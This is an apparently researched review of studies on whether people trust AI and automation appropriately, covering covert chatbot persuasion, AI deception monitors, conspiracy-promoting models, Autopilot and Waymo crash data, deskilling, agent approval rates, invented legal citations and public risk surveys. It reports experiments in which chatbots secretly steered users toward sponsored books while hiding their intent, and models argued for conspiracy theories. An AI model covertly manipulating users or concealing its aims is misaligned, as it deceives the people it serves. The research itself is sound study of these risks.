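Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to testing honesty, because they gave the AI a goal that its users didn't know about. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored products to promote. People using the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. People using a chatbot that tried to persuade them chose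 one 61.2% of the time.

Most participants noticed no steering, and when the model had instructions to hide its intent, fewer than 10% detected it. Sponsorship was random, so it didn't indicate whether a book would suit the reader. People who assumed that the chatbot was choosing purely on their behalf were wrong, even if they enjoyed the book. Labelling the books "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce the effect. Together with the experiment on flattery from a supposed human or AI, this suggests that accurate disclosure can fail to change what people do.

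The detection figure isn't comparable with the 54% accuracy people achieve when judging whether other people are lying. Salvi's participants had come to choose a book and had to become suspicious unprompted, whereas volunteers in lie-detection experiments know that some speakers are lying. Researchers could test detection directly by having a model answer some questions honestly and others deceptively, recording which were which, and asking people to tell them apart. If half the answers were deceptive, guessing would score 50%.

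*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares how human participants and an automated monitor labelled AI responses as deceptive or not. Once responses that the participants found unclear were excluded, they agreed that 94% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive, and the monitor flagged 89% of the responses that they considered deceptive. But nobody knew which responses really were deceptive, so the participants and the monitor could have agreed and both been wrong. None of these three studies reports how accurately people detect AI deception, so they leave open whether people do better or worse than chance with the models of 2026.

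People could plausibly be either worse or better at detecting lies from a chatbot than from a person. A chatbot has no face or voice to give it away, though these reveal little about human liars. But a suspicious user can ask it the same question in ten separate conversations and compare the answers, which is impossible with a human stranger. This would expose a model that contradicts itself, but not one that gives the same false answer every time.

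### Trusting a machine because it is convenient

People in the experiments so far gained nothing by letting a machine mislead them. In other situations, people stand to gain from trusting a system they ought to question. Miazek and Bocian (2025), cited by Everett and colleagues, found that people were less likely to see an AI system's unfair decision as immoral or unjust when they benefited from it. The decision is equally unfair whoever benefits, so at least some of these people let their own interests affect their moral trust.

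Everett and colleagues also cite a study by Köbis and others (2025) that used a die-rolling task. Such tasks usually pay people according to the number they report, so people can earn more by lying. Participants were more likely to be dishonest when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. Everett and colleagues suggest that delegation puts some distance between people and the lie, lets them deny having intended it, and shifts the blame. They also mention a simulated drone strike in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI system assisted them.

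Someone who delegates a lie to a machine may judge the machine correctly, because he expects it to cheat for him and it does. The loss falls on whoever pays for the false report. Teaching users to estimate reliability more accurately wouldn't prevent this, and might even help them choose a machine that cheats more reliably. Protection has to come from the people who bear the loss, or from rules that keep users responsible for what they delegate.

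Irlenbusch cites an experiment by Svirsky (2022), which found that people sometimes avoid learning what will happen to their data when knowing would be uncomfortable or force a difficult choice. Everett and colleagues report that people trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves, and trust cars that protect passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians. Both sources summarise these studies in a sentence or less each and give no effect sizes, so this is better evidence that motivated trust exists than of how much it distorts judgement.

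### Correcting false beliefs

A persuasive machine can also lead people towards the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted. Undertrust would have done harm here, because anyone who refused on principle to listen to the machine would have kept a false belief.

The same ability works in the other direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them, and concluded that people have no built-in tendency to resist a misleading AI more than an informative one. Suppose a conversation moves people d points towards whatever the AI argues, true or false, and a share t of conversations argue for the truth. The average movement towards the truth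 is then

td − (1 − t)d = (2t − 1)d

If d is 10 points and 90% of conversations argue for the truth, people end up 8 points closer to it on average. At 50% they get no closer, and below 50% listening moves them further away. Under these assumptions, listeners don't separate good arguments from bad, so whether trust makes them more accurate depends on what the machines argue for.

Some results from Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth has an advantage. Large changes of belief were more common when the AI argued against conspiracy theories than when it argued for them, and later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments for them. When participants wrote mock social media posts, conversations against the theories improved the posts considerably, while conversations for them had little effect. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

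Telling a model to use only accurate information also made it far less effective at promoting them. The instruction removes many false claims before they reach listeners, who have been found to be poor at screening them out. But it protects people only if whoever runs the model chooses to include it, and users usually can't see the instructions a chatbot has received.

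## Evidence from automated systems in everyday use

Most experiments on trust in machines last a single session, so they can't show how months or years of relying on a machine change the people who use it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that such reliance makes people worse at the job that automation leaves them. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

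Operators need skill to take over from an automatic controller, and that skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new level of output with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Experts who have spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like novices when they take over, and they take over when something has already gone wrong. They also lack a feel for the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in half an hour before their shift to get one. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never learn.

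Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't keep them alert, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator will have trouble telling which of its decisions are wrong.

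Both problems get worse as machines improve, because the operator of a machine that rarely fails gets less practice and has less reason to watch it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators, and that designers make failures obvious. Her paper doesn't include figures for how often people fail to take over in time. Driving is a better place to look for them, because governments count crashes and some companies publish their mileage.

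### Drivers who stop watching

Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer the car and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over, which is the job Bainbridge thought people do badly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, investigated how drivers were doing this job. Its report, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The investigators set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

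For 109 of these frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. In 82% of the 135 crashes with records of how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. Drivers had crashed in this way while passing Autopilot's checks on whether they were paying attention.

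In its closing summary, NHTSA blamed a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse seems to have played a part. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the car drives itself, and the design for discouraging drivers from helping to steer, because the automatic steering switched off when they tried to adjust it by hand. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls, so these figures are for the system before the recall.

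Some of these drivers probably overtrusted Autopilot. Others may have known that it needed watching but been unable to keep watching, which is a limit on attention rather than a mistaken belief. We can't tell these two causes apart from crash records. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes both that supervising such systems is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much.

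The records also don't show how common inattention is, because they leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time. Inattentive drivers would account for 82% of crashes if one Autopilot driver in ten were inattentive when a hazard appeared and 41 times as likely to crash as attentive ones, or if half were inattentive and about 4.6 times as likely to crash. NHTSA couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate. Tesla automatically learns of few crashes other than those that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of the crashes that American police record set off airbags. The investigation is therefore strong evidence that some drivers relied on Autopilot when they shouldn't have, but it doesn't establish whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall.

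### Driverless taxis and public fear

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis for which anyone can calculate a crash rate, because it publishes its mileage and most of its competitors don't. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers in all three categories studied: crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent.

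The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has since made its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a paper submitted to a journal, compares about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same cities. Waymo publishes more recent figures on its website, covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026.

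| Who made the comparison | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | With an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo | With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo | With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

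The two sets of injury rates differ more than twofold, mainly because Waymo counts any alleged injury and adds an estimate for injury crashes that human drivers never report. The percentage reductions are almost the same.

The hardest part of such comparisons is deciding which crashes to count, because companies have had to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' accounts and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 of 372 driverless Waymo crashes. Keeping all 372 would have put Waymo's rate at about 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate. The result depends heavily on their judgement, but they would have had to miss more than two-thirds of the police-reportable crashes for Waymo to be no safer than human drivers.

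The companies that operate automated cars write the accounts of their crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crashes from these accounts. The model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which, according to the recorded points of contact, the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Its answers tended to follow the operator's version. When Jang used the recorded points of contact instead, automated cars were still the ones that ran into the vehicle in front far less often than human drivers were. Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers and property damage claims were 88% less frequent.

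Easier driving conditions don't seem to explain why Waymo looks safe. Teoh and colleagues left out motorways, where Waymo didn't carry passengers without a driver at the time. Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that Waymo's cars drive more than average at dangerous times and in dangerous places. Human drivers who drove at the same times and in the same places would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as human drivers in general.

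A better objection is that about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang, who studied several operators, estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. This doesn't affect the comparison of all police-reportable crashes, but it means the injury figures partly reflect the absence of people in the cars.

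Waymo's record on deaths is still short. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had 4,895 fatal crashes, or about 0.022 per million miles, so they would have had about 1.1 in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but by the rule of three its true rate could still have been as high as 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo's larger total gives better evidence, implying about 3 serious or fatal crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. These figures provide little evidence about the risk of a software fault that might affect the whole fleet on one day.

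Most people nonetheless don't want to ride in driverless cars. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of the 5,119 American adults surveyed said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports that in a YouGov survey of eight countries, the share who would feel uncomfortable ranged from 41% in Poland to 73% in Britain.

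Someone who refuses a Waymo in Phoenix because she thinks it more likely to crash than an ordinary taxi is probably wrong. But these questions asked about comfort, which depends on more than the chance of a crash. More than 60% of the British respondents expected driverless vehicles to harm jobs, which worried them more than safety did. A campaign group's poll, reported in Fox 7 Austin's *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles*, did ask about safety. Only 36% of respondents in Austin and 22% in Houston considered the vehicles safe. They may still have been applying a stricter standard than the average human driver, whose crash rate includes drunk and distracted driving.

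People may also be thinking of other companies. The same campaign group counted at least 14 crashes in 800,000 miles by Tesla's robotaxis, or 17.5 per million miles. That figure may include minor scrapes, so it can't be compared with Waymo's 1.28, but it gives no reason to assume that every driverless taxi is as safe as Waymo's. Given the surveys and crash rates, people probably undertrust Waymo, but it's unclear whether they undertrust driverless cars in general.

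People who have ridden in driverless taxis think better of them. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Bold people are more likely to try a driverless taxi, which must explain some of that difference. In a survey by the industry firm Cox Automotive, 83% of riders said the ride had improved their opinion, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). However, about one in five people in that survey had taken such a ride, four times the share in Pew's, so its sample may have been unusually keen.

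A smooth ride is poor evidence that a car is safe. At the rates Teoh and colleagues found, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 156,000 chance of ending in a police-reportable crash with Waymo, and about a 1 in 49,000 chance with a human driver. No passenger could detect that difference from experience. Riders seem to have moved towards the right opinion of Waymo because their rides went smoothly, but smooth rides would also have led them to trust a much more dangerous car.

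### Doctors working without their AI tool

Driving data cover people while they are using a machine. Bainbridge's warning about skill also applies when they have to work without it, and a study of colonoscopies in Poland offers some evidence on this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with these systems.

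*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5).

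Loss of skill is one explanation, since doctors may have come to depend on the marks on the screen and searched less carefully without them. But nobody assigned patients at random, so those examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. The centres also carried out more examinations in the second period (1,382, of which 734 used AI) than in the first (795), so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, detection in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% that doctors had achieved without it in the first. If the tool helps, something besides lost skill was probably lowering detection in those months.

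A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months, then have all of them examine similar patients without it. Until someone does this, the Polish result is a reason to take Bainbridge's warning seriously in medicine, but only weak evidence of the effect's size. Three months is also short compared with a career, and doctors who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that these doctors might have lost.

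### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Doctors can't easily notice a 6-point fall in their own detection rate, because they don't find out which adenomas they missed. Programmers know when they started and finished a task, so they might seem better placed to notice a change in their speed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared programmers' impressions with measured times in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for years, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

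Before starting, the programmers expected the AI tools to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval about 2% to 39% longer).

This study is rare in measuring belief and performance in the same unit during real work. It also shows why experience may not correct a mistake. A programmer who finishes a task with AI in two hours never learns how long it would have taken without AI, just as an investor who turns away an honest broker never learns that he was honest. However, the sample was small, and these programmers knew their projects unusually well, so the tools could help them less.

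The slowdown seems to have ended. METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial seemed to work about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the results unreliable and thought they probably underestimated the speedup, because many programmers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Better tools may have made the programmers' optimism of early 2025 partly accurate since then, but it wasn't accurate when they expressed it.

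The programmers' refusal to work without AI is a sign of growing reliance, and it shows how reliance can distort the evidence about whether it is justified. If everyone who values a tool refuses to join the group that works without it, researchers can measure its effect only on people who value it less.

### Approving what AI agents do

Programmers now also use AI agents, which carry out a series of actions such as editing files and running commands. Many agents ask for permission before each step unless the user turns this off. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

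Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be sensible, because a user who has learned where the agent goes wrong can focus on those places, but Tesla also expected Autopilot drivers to step in when needed. Experienced users may also have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder work.

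Asking permission for every step is not a reliable protection either. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of the requests they saw. If one request in 1,000 would do harm, a user who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time and will approve every harmful request. A high approval rate is consistent with both careful checking and none. To judge whether users trust the agent too much, researchers would need to know how many harmful requests users approve, which the published rates don't include. Anthropic also sells the product, and outsiders can't easily check figures from its private records.

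### Invented citations in court

When somebody checks the citations in court filings, some turn out to be cases invented by a language model, with plausible names and dates. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. By the spring of 2026, it had more than 1,000 entries from around the world. Many concern people who represented themselves and may not have known how to check a citation.

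Lawyers know how to look up a case, and it takes only a few minutes. Unlike a driver with five seconds to react, they had plenty of time. Their mistakes are good evidence that people sometimes rely on AI output without checking it, even when checking is easy and an error could damage their careers. The mistakes continued after the problem had become well known in the profession, so warnings alone evidently don't prevent them.

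The database can't show how often this happens. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the 1,000 cases could come from a tiny share of users or a substantial one. The number of entries can rise because more lawyers use AI, because they check less, or because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look. Some fabrications must also go unnoticed, especially when the other side has no lawyer.

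### Missing successes and compulsory reliance

Records of failure make users look more careless than they are, because they leave out users who check carefully, such as a lawyer who finds and deletes an invented case from a draft or a programmer who reads an agent's request properly before approving it. Publicity makes this worse, because news outlets report crashes involving driverless taxis but not safe trips. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, one by an Uber test car in 2018 and one by a Cruise taxi in 2023, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes.

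The number of failures can show a different trend from the rate of failures per use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles rose slightly over time while incidents per million miles fell, though both trends could have been due to chance. The mileage data covered only California and a shorter period than the incident data, which shows that even for cars it can be hard to find usage data that match the incidents. For chatbots and agents, usually only the company that runs them has usage data.

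Deadlines and employers' orders can make people rely on tools they doubt, so even a complete record of use would not measure trust. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant whose operators turned off the automatic control at night and ran the process by hand unless managers were there. Records from supervised shifts alone would have suggested that the operators trusted the machine.

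## Surveys of trust compared with measured risks

Researchers also run surveys to find out what people think of a technology, because usage records show only what people do with it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked how willing people were to trust AI in general, generative AI tools such as chatbots, and AI in healthcare and human resources. On average, 46% were willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, helped pay for the study, but researchers at the University of Melbourne ran it independently.

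### Trust in AI around the world

The share of people willing to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria, and averaged 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. More people agreed that AI systems give accurate and reliable results (65%) than agreed that they are safe and ethically sound (52%). Respondents had high confidence in universities and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest, and generally less in governments. Confidence in large technology companies was high in emerging economies and lower in advanced ones. Seventy per cent of respondents thought AI needs regulation, and 43% considered existing laws adequate.

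Finns and Nigerians can differ in how much they trust the same chatbots without either group being wrong. Someone who can't see a doctor has more to gain from a medical chatbot than someone with a good clinic nearby, so she can sensibly use a less reliable one. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may bring larger benefits where services such as medical care are scarce. The differences in trust between advanced and emerging economies remained after the researchers allowed for age and education. However, an online survey misses people without internet access, who are more common in Nigeria than in Finland, and people in different countries may use the same rating scale differently.

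The researchers had also surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In those countries, trust fell while use grew.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |

Gillespie and colleagues think that experience taught people about AI's limits and made their trust more realistic. They may be right, but AI systems also became more capable between 2022 and 2024. The fall in trust was an improvement if people trusted AI far too much in 2022, but it left their trust too low if it had been about right. People may also have been thinking of different technologies in the two surveys, since few had used a chatbot like ChatGPT before the first one.

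Choosing between these explanations requires a measure of actual risk, such as Waymo's crash record for driverless taxis. But "AI" has no single failure rate, because the term covers spam filters, chatbots and weapons.

### How much risk people will accept

Only 30% of Australians think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, the lowest share in any of the 47 countries surveyed, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The level of pessimism depends on the question. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), a text-message poll of 3,543 people, 65% agreed with the statement in the title and the other 35% took the opposite view. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a survey for the Safe AI Campaign, which campaigns for regulation, found that 46% said the risks outweigh the benefits. Roy Morgan offered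 no answer for people who thought the good and bad effects were about equal, which may explain some of the difference.

A survey of 933 Australians asked how much risk from AI they would accept. Michael Noetel, a psychologist who worked on the survey, describes the results in an opinion article, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). The technical report dates from November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to make AI safe. When they had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much.

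About 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

These answers concern the threshold for relying on AI, whereas questions about trust concern how people expect it to behave. By the threshold rule, someone can sensibly refuse a 1% risk if she considers the catastrophe at least 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. Many people would put the ratio higher if the catastrophe could kill everyone. Measuring AI's reliability could not prove her answer wrong, because it reflects her values. Her answer may not be firm, though, since few people have had to decide how large a risk of catastrophe they would tolerate.

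Noetel compares the public's standard with forecasts of catastrophe and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as flying. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, so this multiple implies about 600,000 deaths a year from AI. That figure is an average over possible futures, most of which contain no catastrophe, rather than a count of actual deaths. For example, a 0.5% chance of killing eight billion people at some point in the next 75 years works out at about 530,000 expected deaths a year. The comparison usefully shows how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters, but it sets accident records for aviation against opinions about AI.

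Noetel also argues that distrust is holding back the use of AI in Australia. When asked what stops people using it, 57% of respondents mentioned privacy and 32% mentioned distrust of the companies that make it. But Australia had one of the largest increases in the use of AI at work among the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, though distrust may still have slowed this growth.

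### What people say and what they do

Worldwide, 66% of people in the Melbourne survey said they regularly used AI on purpose, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Trust and use correlated at 0.48, so trust accounted for about 23% (0.48²) of the variation in use.

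Social pressure may explain some of this use, since half of the employees feared being left behind if they didn't use AI. Everett and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat use of AI as evidence of public trust. Anxiety about new technology may also stop people from using a system they say they trust.

Experiments on moral advice show that distrust can have little effect on whether people follow advice, even when they are free to ignore it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but followed both about equally. The difference in trust was clearest when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it was based on the overall consequences of actions. People moved towards the AI's advice especially when it was based on duties and rules. Agrawal (2023), in *From OECD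 to India*, describes a similar result for high-stakes decisions. People in India and in richer countries differed in how they trusted AI and human experts, but relied on their advice to almost the same extent.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) examined what makes people follow moral advice from AI in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In their first study, participants read advice about everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. A language model had written all of it, but some participants believed it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more trustworthy than the AI but found both equally persuasive.

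In the second study, people used a real language model set up to give either sensible or inappropriate, rambling advice. It then appeared to advise them on the same everyday dilemmas. People who had seen it perform badly followed this later advice as much as people who had seen it perform well. In the third study, advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have put them off. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each response separately, by whether the advice seems good enough.

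This did not necessarily lead participants into error, because the later advice was sensible whichever version of the model they had used, and moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer. But it would be a poor habit with an adviser whose bad advice sounds sensible, because the adviser's record would then be their only reason for caution. The experiments also show a limit to using surveys as evidence about risk, since people who tell pollsters they are wary of AI may still do much of what AI systems recommend.

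### Nuclear power as a test case

Nuclear power allows a better comparison, because reactors have run for decades and researchers have estimated how many deaths they cause. In the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. The groups were members of the League of Women Voters, college students, members of a business club, and 15 professional risk assessors.

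| | League members | Students | Club members | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each item killed in a year. The other groups' rankings didn't, but ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain the difference. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, even though they estimated that it killed the fewest people in an average year, because they were thinking about a very bad year, in which many of them expected 10,000 deaths or more. Slovic later found that people judge a technology to be riskier when they dread it, have no control over it or believe that science doesn't understand it well, all of which applied to nuclear power.

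The psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright argued in 2001 that studies like this are weak evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than the public. Slovic's experts were few, and most knew no more about reactors than about most other items on the list. They may also have understood "risk" to mean annual deaths, while the public had something broader in mind. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 488 Germans, makes a related objection to leaving decisions about AI to experts. Technical knowledge doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable in return for a benefit.

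Deaths per unit of electricity are a benchmark that doesn't depend on what experts think of public attitudes. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, and about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. Researchers disagree about how many people Chernobyl's radiation will eventually kill, and modern coal plants are cleaner than the ones behind that estimate. But even if the nuclear figure were ten times higher, coal would still be about 80 times as deadly. People who prefer coal because they think it kills fewer people are badly mistaken.

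### What closing reactors cost

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. People used less electricity, including for heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that contained 28% of the population. The national total would be about 4,600 if people elsewhere responded in the same way. The researchers cite estimates that the evacuation killed about 1,230 people and that radiation may eventually kill about 130.

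Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of the accident and decided to close the rest by 2022. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the version published in 2022, they put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from these deaths.

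The closures also removed the risk of an accident in the closed reactors. By 2011, the world's reactors had suffered three major accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in roughly 15,000 years of combined operation, or one in 5,000 reactor-years. Germany had closed ten reactors by the end of 2017, so at that rate it was avoiding a 0.2% chance of a major accident each year. For the closures to save as many lives as the pollution cost, an average accident would have to kill

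1,100 / 0.002 = 550,000 people

This is far more than most estimates for Chernobyl, the worst of the three. An accident also makes land uninhabitable and forces people from their homes, but Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to justify the closures.

Opponents of nuclear power can reply that events at Fukushima partly justified their distrust of the plant's operator and of the experts who vouched for its safety. In 2002 the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), admitted falsifying safety records. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, which could withstand less than 6, but the company didn't build better defences before the 2011 tsunami. In 2012 a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion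 between TEPCO, the government and the regulators.

But the operator's dishonesty didn't make permanent closure the safer choice. Japan had good reason to stop its reactors for inspection, because nobody knew how many others had similar faults. But each further winter without them caused more deaths, which a decision based on TEPCO's character didn't take into account. The reply is even weaker for Germany, where different companies ran the reactors and no comparable tsunami threatened them. Governments can also keep a distrusted company's plants open under stricter supervision.

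Public fear also can't be blamed for all of these deaths. German governments had planned to phase out nuclear power since about 2000, partly because of radioactive waste. They could also have closed coal plants first, and the Japanese government could have subsidised heating. The two studies are good evidence that rejecting a fairly safe technology can kill people, but they don't measure how many of those deaths resulted from misjudging the risk.

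### Why lost trust is slow to return

In 1993 Slovic argued that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He had asked 103 students how much each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as falsified safety records, had a much larger effect than good news, such as careful staff training. The good news that raised trust most was that a local board had gained the legal power to close the plant. Slovic suggested that bad events are more noticeable than good ones, that people find bad news more credible, and that selective feedback sustains distrust.

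This asymmetry can be rational. Suppose each year an honest operator has a 1% chance of being caught hiding a fault, and a dishonest one has a 20% chance. A discovery multiplies the odds that the operator is dishonest by 0.20/0.01, or 20. A year without one divides them by only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, so it would take about 14 such years to bring the odds back to where they started. People go wrong if they keep holding an old scandal against a plant after new owners and regulators have taken over, because the scandal is much weaker evidence about the new owners and regulators.

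Later research suggests the asymmetry isn't universal. Slovic's bad news mostly described specific events and his good news mostly general policies, which may have made the good news seem less impressive. In a 2004 study of genetically modified food in Britain, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found that people with strong views interpreted both good and bad news in line with what they already believed. Bad news had the greater effect mainly on people in the middle. A scandal may therefore sway a technology's committed supporters less than Slovic's result implies.

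### The right amount of trust

*The Right Amount of Trust*, by the economists Jeffrey Butler, Paola Giuliano and Luigi Guiso, compares trust and income using a European survey in which people rated from 0 to 10 how far most people can be trusted. Income was highest among those who answered about 8. Those who answered 10 earned about 7% less, and those who answered 0 earned about 14% less.
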